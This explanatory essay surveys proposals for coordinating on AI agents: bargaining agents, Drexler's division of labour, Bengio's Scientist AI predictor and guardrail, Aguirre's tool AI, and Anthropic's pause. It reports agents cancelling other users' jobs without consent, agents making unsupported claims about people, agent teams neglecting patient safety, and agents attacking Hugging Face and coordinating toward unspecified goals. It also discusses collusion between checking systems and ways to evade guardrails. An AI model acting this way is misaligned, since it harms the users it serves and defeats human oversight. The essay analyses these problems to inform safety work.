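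In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the researcher Seth Herd expects the first aligned AGIs to follow the orders of whoever controls them, because the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. Obedience may also be easier to engineer than good values, and it lets people correct mistakes along the way. If AI improves gradually, the first AGI will not be strong enough to stop all other AGIs without great risk or bloodshed, so its owners may not try. More and more people would then command AGIs that can improve themselves.

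Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Any owner could tell an AGI to hide, build up its abilities and strike first, and whoever did so would probably win. The nuclear standoff is similar, and people have survived it so far, but only nine countries have taken part. Herd thinks a handful of governments with superintelligences might also survive for a while. After discussing the scenario with readers, he concluded the first owners would probably attempt a pivotal act after all. He hopes they would declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits.

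This scenario depends on attack being much easier than defence and on an AGI being able to grow in secret, and nobody knows whether either is true. A reader of Critch's essay suggested that a leading safe project could instead help others defend themselves, with vaccines, deterrence and better ways to reach compromises. Herd's more basic point is that an agent that does what its owner intends will also do so when the owner intends to harm someone, and this holds regardless of who would win a war. Progress on alignment would therefore make it more urgent to decide who may command such agents. As an answer, Herd hopes for a moratorium and a deal to share the benefits.

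### Giving up agents is a lasting commitment

Doing without powerful agents turns a technical problem into a social one. If nobody builds them, nobody has to align them, but everyone who could build one has to refrain for as long as agents remain attractive. Developers can copy an alignment method once it works, but they have to keep an agreement every year. If an agreement had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting fifty. A delay to give alignment researchers time is therefore much less demanding than a permanent ban.

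Steven Byrnes once argued that building agents does not remove the need for people to agree on a limit to AI development. However good a safe design is, he reasoned, someone will be tempted to try a more powerful and less safe one. At some point people will have to stop relying on engineering and agree not to go further, and he thought they might as well do so once they have good "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. He made this argument in an old post that he has since said no longer reflects his thinking.

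Byrnes expected that agreement to be easier to keep than one about safe agents. An employee who wanted to misuse a safe agent might only have to remove the code that makes it ask permission, while turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work. Inspectors might also be able to check a rule that advanced AI may only display output on a screen, whereas a rule limiting an agent's impact would be far more complicated. Simple scaffolds now turn chatbots into agents, which considerably weakens the argument that converting an oracle would take more work.

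His critics doubted that such a rule would keep people in control. One described soldiers who rely on a robot to locate snipers. If the soldiers always shoot where the robot points, giving it a gun would only remove a formality. The same critic listed pressures on armed forces to automate. For example, a remotely piloted submarine cannot keep radio silence, and air combat already strains human reaction times. Another critic expected unrestricted agents to keep outperforming any combination of a person and an oracle, so the temptation to break the agreement would never go away.

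Byrnes has the stronger argument on one point. An aligned agent removes the need for a lasting agreement only if it also stops others from building unsafe agents, which requires a pivotal act or something close to it. Otherwise, both approaches depend on people continuing to follow a rule. They differ in what the rule prohibits and how much people give up by following it.

### Could agents bargain for everyone?

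The second version of the claim, which does not need any single agent to rule, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. Suppose a workshop would earn an extra $500 a week by running at night, and the noise would cost its neighbours $300 a week in lost sleep. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the workshop can pay them $400, and everyone is better off. If the workshop has a right to make noise, the neighbours will not offer enough to stop it. The workshop runs at night in either case, and the law only determines whether it pays the neighbours. But if the neighbours have the right and it costs $250 a week to find them all, agree on terms and enforce the deal, that cost exceeds the $200 gain and the workshop stays shut at night.

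In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that personal agents could reduce these costs to almost nothing. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma quotes diesel trucks a high price for using the street. A truck's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour and either pays or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, all the agents drop their prices to clear her way. Krier thinks this would work better than a ban, which treats trivial and serious harms alike, and better than a central planner, who cannot know what each household cares about.

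Krier spends much of the essay on what could go wrong, including hold-outs who demand an absurd sum because a project needs everyone's consent. He suggests that homeowners join a bargaining club. Each privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer to the developer. He argues that homeowners would not benefit from exaggerating, because it could make the deal fail and everyone would receive the same price anyway.

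Owners can still gain by exaggerating the minimum they would accept. Suppose ten owners would each accept $1,000 and the developer would pay up to $15,000 in total. If everyone receives the same amount and nobody has to take less than their stated minimum, the highest minimum sets the price. An owner who enters $1,400 raises the payment for all ten, and the developer still agrees because the total is $14,000. If another owner enters $1,600, the total rises to $16,000 and the deal fails, although everyone wanted it. Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim, which would discourage exaggeration, but someone with the power to tax would have to impose it.

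Under the proposal, people must also settle who has which rights before bargaining starts. Rich people can pay more to get their way, and a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash. Krier would therefore start from existing law, leave changes to democratic politics, and make some community decisions by equal votes instead of payments. He suggests public vouchers so that everyone can afford an agent. Courts would still have to enforce the deals.

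Governments are harder to bind. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because no outside authority can hold them to a contract. The United States and China would face the same difficulty in any deal to slow down AI. Krier hopes that agents will make abuses easier to see. But he accepts that pricing cannot deal with someone who intends to release a pathogen, or with a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation, and he leaves both to the state. By his own account, then, bargaining agents would help with noise, traffic and housing but would not remove the kind of danger that leads people to propose limits on agents.

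### Whose side is the agent on?

Easier bargaining helps people only if their agents represent them well. Krier expects competition to ensure this, because users will leave agents that serve them badly. But users may not know when they are being served badly. *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, points out that someone whose agent finds a satisfactory price cannot tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent favours sponsored products.

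For one week, Anthropic's *Project Deal* ran a classified-ads marketplace for the company's San Francisco employees, with Claude agents bargaining on both sides. The 69 participants' agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. When a stronger and a weaker model were both in the market, the stronger one earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average deal, yet people with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. The experiment was small, and colleagues selling each other used goods have little reason to cheat. Even so, it is some evidence against Krier's comparison of agents to smartphones, which are no better for a billionaire than for anyone else.

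Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, survey the economics of such markets and find further problems. An agent can never have a complete description of what its user wants. If agents' mistakes are random, they may cancel out across a large market, but if many agents share the same bias, prices will no longer reflect what people want. In one model the survey describes, AI "clones" search an unlimited pool for a good match for their users. When a match depends on enough qualities, even small errors in how the clones represent people make this search worse than meeting just two candidates in person.

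Agents may also bargain too hard or cooperate too well. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal tends to get better terms, so each user has a reason to choose a stubborn agent. If everyone does, many good deals will fail. Pricing algorithms have learned in experiments to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of the same effect among German petrol stations after 2017. Such agents solve a coordination problem for sellers at the expense of their customers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They leave open whether people would be better off overall.

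### When every user has an agent

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when agents for different people share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and ran most of them 20 times with each arrangement of agents. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent received everyone's requests. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. Each request was easy enough for current models, so a poor result would point to bad coordination. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5.

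| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Programmers share machines that test code before a deadline | Value of changes released, compared with the best possible plan | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

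In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes varied. In the computing scenarios, many agents did nothing, and this became more common as the groups grew. With four researchers, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but with sixteen only 10% did. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen more often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so overriding some members could improve the group's result.

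More communication did not always improve results. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 did better when it could not send messages (81.0%) than when it could (69.5%). Among the personal assistants, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered without having read it. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unsupported claim about a person, according to another AI model that judged the transcripts.

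Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy for each setting. In the computing scenarios, they added a lead agent instructed to put the most valuable jobs first, and groups of four and eight then did better than the coordinator. Stricter booking instructions raised the clinic's success rate above 90% for both models. For the personal assistants, they repeated failed runs with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these repeat runs succeeded, compared with 46% without the software.

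These results undermine the assumption that capable agents with a way to talk will find a good arrangement by themselves. They do not refute Krier, because none of the settings had the priced and enforceable contracts he has in mind. The study also compared separate agents with one agent coordinating for everyone, not with people negotiating for themselves, who might have done worse than either. The coordinator had an advantage because it learned directly what everyone wanted and no user tried to deceive it.

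### When the agents share a goal

Trouble can also arise when users don't conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. All ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals. The main task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

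The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 of them had sepsis. The researchers took the single agent's choice as the standard and measured how far teams fell below it on safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

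Greater capability did not always make teams worse. In a second task, agents wrote software to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

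Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to assume that someone else will help. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to try to fix harm they noticed. In a statistical analysis across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the software, discovered harm and attempted a repair. In the news task, the explanation held consistently for only one model. The AI model that classified the agents' conduct also had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its classifications.

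Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and permitted to change any part of it. The researchers tested only Claude models, and a single agent's choice between lives and money is not necessarily right. But each agent in these teams was aligned by the usual tests, and the agents had no conflicting interests, so the failure came from how the work was organised.

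### Which parts agents can take over

If three AI developers would each pause as long as the others did, agents could quickly and cheaply compare thousands of possible terms, find one that suits all three, and watch records for signs of a breach. This might be most of the work of coordinating a pause if the developers disagreed only about details and a court could enforce the contract.

Trust would be harder to supply. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical result in which programs cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma because each can read the other's code. For example, a program might cooperate only if its opponent's code matches its own, and then neither side gains by changing its program. People cannot usually make such a commitment, so software has an advantage here. But today's models are much harder to interpret than a short program. Each developer would also have to know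 that its rival was running the code it had shown and had no other project elsewhere. The developers would need to let outsiders inspect their computers, and people would have to decide whether to allow that.

Agents also create coordination problems of their own. *Worse Together* and *Aligning AI Teams* both found such problems among models that performed well alone, and both used remedies familiar from human organisations: someone in charge, written rules and checks before acting. A position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026), similarly proposes that researchers test models along with the rules and penalties that govern them, and check whether those penalties are proportionate and reversible.

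An experimenter can put one agent in charge of the others by changing its instructions. Nobody has that authority over competing AI companies or over the United States and China, and giving it to someone would itself take an agreement between them.

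## Can institutions using non-agentic AI do the same work?

People give up less by agreeing to limit agents if they can get most of the benefits in another way. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) hope that safer systems with many of the same benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on global rules. There are three main designs for such systems. Eric Drexler would divide large projects among many AI systems and leave the main decisions to people. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. Anthony Aguirre would allow most kinds of AI, but none that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

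### Drexler's division of labour

Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent with goals of its own. He later called this an "open agency", using "agency" to mean an organisation. In January 2026 he brought the argument together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

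The model copies the way institutions carry out large projects. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems on problems and trade-offs. Separate systems then carry out parts of the plan, each with its own task, budget and deadline. Other systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan, or even its aims. Drexler points out that people reached the Moon by organizing work this way, although nobody involved understood the whole project.

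When one agent does everything, its goal and plan may be hidden inside the system. In an open agency, the goal is an instruction that people write and can change. The plan has to be written down because other systems must be able to follow it, and Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans.

He also thinks that bounded tasks avoid much of the danger. A system with an open-ended goal has a reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. A system that has to finish an assignment by Friday for less than $10,000 has little use for either. However, the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 also had bounded tasks. A deadline and a budget may discourage a system from spending years seeking power, but they do not stop it from taking a harmful shortcut during the task.

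Drexler describes roles that a highly capable model could fill, so his arrangement does not depend on weak AI. Some of the systems that carry out the plan could be agents that take many steps on their own, but the arrangement excludes a single system that makes the plan, carries it out and judges the result. Drexler accepts single agents for jobs such as driving, which one person can do and which require quick decisions.

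### One vaccine plant, built two ways

Drexler thinks his model suits tasks such as building a factory. Suppose a health ministry has $400 million and three years to build a plant that makes 50 million doses of vaccine a year.

An autonomous agent would receive the goal, access to the money and the authority to sign contracts. It would compare sites, choose a production method, hire builders and order equipment. If a supplier went bankrupt, it would find another and adjust the design. The ministry would set the goal and then read monthly reports written by the agent.

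Under Drexler's arrangement, people would make decisions at four more points. The waiting times in the table are invented, but they show where the delay would occur.

| Stage | Autonomous agent | Drexler's arrangement | What people decide, and the added wait | How an error could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the site and production method | Three systems propose plans and others criticise them | The ministry's board chooses a plan (4 weeks) | Every system relies on the same faulty records |
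| Contracts | Chooses suppliers and signs | One system compares bids within a fixed budget | An official signs the large contracts (2 weeks) | The official reads a summary that omits a supplier's poor record |
| Construction | Changes the design when problems arise | Several systems schedule the work but cannot change the design | Engineers approve eight changes (half a week each) | Two changes are safe separately but not together |
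| Start-up | Tests its own work and starts production | A system that had no part in the work checks the tests | The plant's manager approves the start (2 weeks) | The tests miss a rare form of contamination |

The four decision points add 12 weeks, or about 8% of a three-year project. If AI cut the rest of the work to six months, the same 12 weeks would add 46% to it. Gwern's trading firm has the same problem. But a vaccine plant also has to wait for concrete to set, equipment to arrive and a regulator to inspect the first batches, so AI may not shorten the work that much. Still, in a pandemic, a 12-week delay could lead to many deaths.

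The slower process gives more people and systems a chance to notice mistakes. For example, official records might describe the local electricity supply as reliable when it often fails, and a power cut would spoil a batch. An autonomous agent that trusted the records would design the plant around them, and would probably not test for power cuts later. Under Drexler's arrangement, a critic, a board member or an engineer might ask about backup generators.

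This helps less if the reviewers make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss one serious error in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only about one error in a thousand. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about one in twenty. AI systems trained on the same records could easily share a blind spot, and a board that relies on their advice might share it too.

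### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues' design, the Scientist AI, changes the AI itself. They argue that an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would output only probabilities, and its training should give it no goals. If someone entered the statement "this plant will be producing vaccine by June", it might output 0.6.

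In the 2025 version, a "world model" proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an "inference machine" uses them to answer questions. The system gives more weight to theories that fit the data and to simpler ones. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its initial weight.

The Scientist AI averages its answer over all plausible theories. Suppose two theories explain a vaccine's trial results equally well, but one implies a 20% risk of a serious side effect and the other implies none. A system that settled on one theory might report no risk. The Scientist AI would report 10%, and the ministry would know it needed another trial.

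To train such a system, developers would first have to rewrite its data. Today's language models learn to continue human text and may pick up human aims and deceptions from it. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, proposes an alternative in *The Case for Scientist AI*. Direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code would be recorded as facts. Nearly everything else would become a record of who said what, so that "this vaccine is safe" might become "the manufacturer said in March that this vaccine is safe". The system would have to estimate whether the vaccine is safe, treating its safety and the manufacturer's wish to sell it as possible explanations for the statement.

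The second requirement is that training never reward the system for the effects of its answers. A system rewarded for correct forecasts could predict that a plant will fail, frighten away the lenders and so make the forecast true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and developers could not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them. It could still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asked. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long-term plan harder to pursue.

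Bengio and colleagues hope that this method will need less real-world data than current ones. The rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from those rules. A system that had learned the laws behind some part of nature could similarly generate its own practice examples. But AlphaGo's developers already knew the rules, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that this kind of training has generally been less successful when the system has to learn the rules as well.

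For scientific research, the system would suggest the experiments most likely to show which theory is right, and people would carry them out. It could help a laboratory develop the vaccine, but people or other software would still have to turn its predictions into the thousands of actions needed to build the plant.

### Using the predictor to check agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents despite the risks, so they also propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The guardrail would consider every plausible meaning of a safety rule, estimate the chance that the proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them, and block the action if the chance is too high. Suppose an agent building the vaccine plant wants to skip a filter test to meet its deadline. If the guardrail estimated a 3% chance of contaminated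 doses and the ministry allowed no more than 0.1%, the test would go ahead.

The guardrail would also check the predictor's own answers. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, and withholds it.

The system judges the danger of an answer by comparing it with the danger of giving none. This works well for the toxin, but it assumes that doing nothing is safe. If the plant's cooling fails, blocking an unusual repair could be more dangerous than allowing it. The designers recognise this and say an agent would need a cautious fallback for such cases.

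Bengio and colleagues also want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so that the agent cannot easily get around it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the frontier developers or persuade them to build the guardrail themselves. LawZero started with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

### How strong is the safety argument?

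A predictor could still develop hidden aims by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is very unlikely. They imagine sorting all possible predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Before training, some fraction of each group would be dangerous even with the guardrail in place. If the largest such fraction is R, and training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group by at most C, then the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

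The proof is short, but nobody can calculate C or R directly, so its conclusion depends on informal reasons for believing that both are small. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for causing harm. R should be small because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together.

The paper illustrates the second point with a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. For 100 users to be seriously harmed, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make all 10,000 mistakes.

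Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. But the figure depends heavily on whether they are. A single flaw in how a predictor models emotional dependence could cause thousands of wrong judgements at once, which would make dangerous predictors far more common than the example suggests. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors among those with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

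The argument also covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden aims. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor among the dangers it leaves out. Since the ideal answers are only the best ones the data allow, even a perfectly honest predictor could miss a danger that nobody had recorded.

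### Aguirre's boundary for tools

Aguirre is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025), he uses "tool AI" broadly, for systems that people can control, even powerful ones. He is concerned about three properties: autonomy, generality (the range of things a system can do) and intelligence. A bidding program in an online auction is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. A small language model is general, and AlphaGo is extremely good at one game. He worries least about systems like these, which have mainly one of the properties. Systems with two are more useful but need much more care, and he would not allow anyone to build a system with a high degree of all three.

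He does not claim that tools are harmless. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can injure someone but has no plans of its own, and an autonomous agent to a pet tiger.

Aguirre would also combine tools into larger systems. One program might design the vaccine, another plan the building work, and a language model explain both to the ministry. Together they could be highly general and capable, although no part would come close to having all three properties. Drexler's arrangement is similar but would allow models of any ability in each role, while Aguirre would limit the models themselves, partly by capping compute.

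People would make the important decisions, and anything a tool did by itself would need a guarantee. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a quantified risk with a justification, such as a mathematical proof that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of ignoring a command to stop. He notes that programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger ones.

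Aguirre thinks that society "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. People have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and many of the most capable systems do only one kind of task. Medicine already has talented researchers, who could achieve far more with better tools. He accepts that some cures would take longer, and that this is a real drawback. But if only a more powerful system could provide some great benefit, people could still build it later, once they knew how to do so safely.

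Carlsmith doubts that tools will deliver as much as Aguirre hopes. Aguirre does not estimate how much would be lost by using tools instead of agents, and the loss would probably vary a lot between fields. Programmers, who already hand over long stretches of work to agents, would notice the difference at once, while a vaccine researcher waiting for trial results might notice much less. Some patients would also not live long enough to benefit from a slower cure.

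Aguirre is also cautious about whether society could manage powerful tools. They could help people design weapons, run scams or manipulate voters, and they would still replace many workers. In 2025 he judged these dangers "probably manageable" as long as tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems at the time. The best systems have improved greatly since then.

### What exists so far

AI systems that make predictions without acting autonomously have already been useful to science. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which researchers use without giving it control of a laboratory. This is evidence that some important scientific work does not need agents, but it is little evidence about projects in which the hard part is organising thousands of actions.

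Parts of Drexler's arrangement are also in everyday use. Developers often combine several models and other software in one system. For example, a traveller can ask for three possible trips, pick one and let the software book it. AI proposes the options, a person decides and a program carries out a bounded task. Drexler gives travel planning as an example and argues that the same pattern would work for much larger projects, but nobody has yet shown this with a project like the vaccine plant.

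Srinivasan and colleagues found that dividing work among a team of agents often made the agents less careful, which gives some reason for doubt. But clear responsibility for safety helped, so how people divide the work seems to matter more than whether they do. The teams also had nobody in the role of Drexler's board.

The Scientist AI is still mostly a proposal. The 2026 paper says what rewriting the training data has to achieve, but gives no finished method for doing it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that their preferred methods for generating theories had been tried only in narrow fields, with much smaller models than frontier developers use. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed theoretical papers and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but no trained Scientist AI.

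LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a tool that attaches to existing models. This follows the short-term part of the 2025 plan, which is to adapt an ordinary language model to estimate risks. Such a guardrail could be useful, but Bengio and colleagues expect much weaker safety guarantees from it than from a system trained from scratch, because the underlying model would still have learned by imitating people.

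### Could the parts work together against people?

The AI systems in Drexler's arrangement might collude instead of checking each other's work. A critic could approve a bad plan, for example, and a reviewer could hide the result. Drexler replies that people can give the systems opposing jobs, train them differently and limit how they communicate. A critic whose job is to find faults gains nothing by protecting the planner. He argues that the arrangement can then be trustworthy even if no single part is.

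Limiting communication may be harder than it sounds. OpenAI failed to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face from exchanging messages. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that agents in recent incidents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". Those agents were all facing the same evaluation and could help each other, so a planner and its critic might not coordinate in the same way, but the incident shows that people cannot assume the two will stay separate.

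Drexler's reply also works better against deliberate collusion than against shared blind spots. The three reviewers can all overlook the power cuts without communicating. The ministry could buy its systems from different companies, but those companies train their models on much of the same text. Bengio's plan to have one copy of the Scientist AI check another has the same weakness, since both copies would have learned the same things. Checks that do not depend on an AI's knowledge would help, such as sending an engineer to measure the electricity supply.

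### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor could try to make an agent out of it. A simple scaffold could query the predictor for the action most likely to get the plant built by June, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. The scaffold would supply the goal that the predictor lacks. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger themselves.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the guardrail would check each question and answer, and that the system would be protected against theft and tampering. This could work while a responsible organisation runs the system on its own computers, but someone with a copy could remove the guardrail. For the same reason, Aguirre wants strict limits on which powerful models developers may release to the public. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures will not be enough, and also call for laws and international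 treaties.

Turning the predictor into an agent is not always misuse. LawZero is studying how to build agents on top of it, with goals and actions handled by separate software that people can inspect. The 2025 paper suggests that the world may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a dangerous one, and that the Scientist AI could help people find out whether a safe one is possible. For LawZero, a predictor that does not act could therefore be a step toward safer agents as well as an alternative to them.

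### Waiting for people while rivals do not

Requiring human approval can also slow a project so much that the approval becomes a formality. If an engineer at the vaccine plant had to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day, each would get less than two and a half minutes. Drexler proposes that people make the choices that matter most, with AI advisers to explain them, and that other systems handle the rest within fixed limits. The ministry would then have to decide in advance which choices matter, and some important ones will look minor at the time. In cyber defence, even one human decision might take too long.

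A rival that removed human decisions could gain an advantage. If two companies were building vaccine plants and one let an agent sign contracts and change the design, that company might open its plant 12 weeks earlier and win the first orders. Drexler doubts it would gain much, because he thinks a large project needs separate planning, management and auditing anyway. That may be true of a factory, where mistakes are expensive and customers and regulators want someone to be accountable. His argument is less convincing for software, where a company can often test a change in minutes and reverse it.

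*Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that AI could make everyone so much richer that countries would no longer find it worth the risk to fight over shares. Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources, and AI could multiply the total by a thousand. If a country values every doubling of its resources equally, keeping its half would be worth about ten doublings, and raising its share to 90% would add less than one more. A country that could count on half would have to be at least 92% sure of winning to justify fighting for 90%, even if losing only left it with what it has today.

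Governments whose priority is to be stronger than their rivals would not value resources this way. Drexler recognises that wealth alone does not make a country secure, so he also wants better defences and ways for rivals to check on each other. He concedes that preventing dangerous agents "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve". Good tools would make an agreement easier to keep, but the company that wanted to open its plant 12 weeks early would still have a reason to break it.

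## What can developers restrain without a law?

A frontier developer can delay training its next model, keep a finished model off the market, or stop building agents without anyone's permission. Carlsmith calls this individual restraint. In collective restraint, several developers slow down together, either by agreement or because someone such as a regulator requires it. A company acting alone controls only its own models, so what it can achieve depends on how far behind its rivals are.

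### Spending a lead or leaving the race

A company that is ahead can "burn a lead" by using its advantage to work on safety. If it is three months ahead, it can spend ten weeks on safety and still come first, but it cannot spend a year. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any company's lead.

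The other option is to leave the race by slowing down or stopping, even if rivals pull ahead. Carlsmith lists several reasons a company might do this. It may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. It may want to reduce the pressure on others, or to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. It could also move its staff and computers to safety research and publish the results for the companies still racing.

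A company can leave frontier development indefinitely, but the remaining companies still pose the original danger. The company that leaves may also have less evidence to study. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous agents, but that current models provide plenty of useful evidence. A company without a frontier model would depend on its former rivals for that evidence.

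### What Anthropic asked for and what it did

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published in September 2026, calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically that summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

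In the essay, Amodei asks every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. He asks companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. He also asks democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would still train models, but Amodei wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

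In the sequel, published on November 30, Amodei outlines a possible law and describes what Anthropic is doing without one. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day wait before using each new one for capabilities research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

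| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The first stage of training for its next model | Research, including research with existing models |
| Pause in general releases until misuse filters improve | New frontier models for the general public | Development and internal use |
| 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier | Using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones | The same research with older models, and other uses of the new one |

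### Why six weeks may gain only a few days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, with a wide range of possible results. The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Lifland says it is probably a slight underestimate.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When training starts in January, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November. The main loss is the help the new model would have given them in the meantime. For example, if the model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back about two and a half days. The 6% is illustrative and doesn't come from the forecasters' model.

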